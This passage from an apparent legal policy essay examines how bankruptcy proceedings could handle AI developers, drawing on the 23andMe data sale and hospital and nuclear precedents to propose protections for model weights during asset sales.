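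At OpenAI, the Foundation must approve any sale of the Group's material assets. But the memorandum requires notice to California's attorney general only for a change in control of the Group and a few other events, which do not include a sale of assets. The Foundation's veto might also fail in bankruptcy, where a court can approve a sale without a shareholder vote.

The sale of 23andMe shows how a bankruptcy court can consider privacy as well as price. The genetic testing company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy forbids it, and provides for an independent ombudsman to advise the court. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. The drug company Regeneron won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but a nonprofit led by 23andMe's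 co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. In June the judge approved the sale to the nonprofit, which had promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

23andMe moved its customers' data into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary, which helped the parties argue that they were not making the kind of transfer to an outsider that some state laws restrict. An AI group could sell a company that holds model weights for the same reason, so any rule on transferring a model should also cover a change in who controls the company that owns it.

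Model weights have less protection than genetic data did. The privacy rules apply to personal information, and a model may not count as that. No ombudsman would have to report on whether a buyer could keep the weights secure. The US government could review a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but a careless American buyer might face no comparable check. Congress could require the court to hear from a security expert and to reject any buyer that did not meet the seller's security standard. It would also have to require the seller to destroy its remaining copies, because a company that sells its weights, unlike one that sells a factory, can still have them afterward.

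A sale can take months, and someone must guard the weights in the meantime. In an American reorganisation, the existing managers usually stay in charge. They can pay security staff ahead of older debts, but only if they have cash or can borrow it, and nobody can make the engineers stay. A cloud supplier generally can't end its contract just because the customer is bankrupt, though it can insist on payment for new services.

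Group structure makes this harder. If Merrow Labs, the training company in the earlier example, went bankrupt after lending 45 engineers to Merrow Apps, the court would control Labs's money and its rights in Model A. But the engineers would be at Apps, a solvent company with no duty to send them back, and Merrow Cloud would still have its copy of the model on a poorly protected server. The bankruptcy stay would stop Cloud from taking Labs's property but would not make it protect that server.

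Hospital bankruptcy offers a partial model. The court normally appoints an ombudsman to monitor patient care, and the costs of closing the hospital safely take priority over its older debts. An AI law could provide for a similar monitor, with access to every company in the group that holds the model. The monitor would still need money that creditors could not take. If the developer kept a year's reserve for security and monitoring in its own bank account, a lender might have a claim on it. American nuclear operators commonly keep the money for dismantling their reactors in trusts outside their control, and an AI developer could do the same with its safety reserve. The trustee could then pay whichever company employed the security guards, even if the developer and its parent were both bankrupt.
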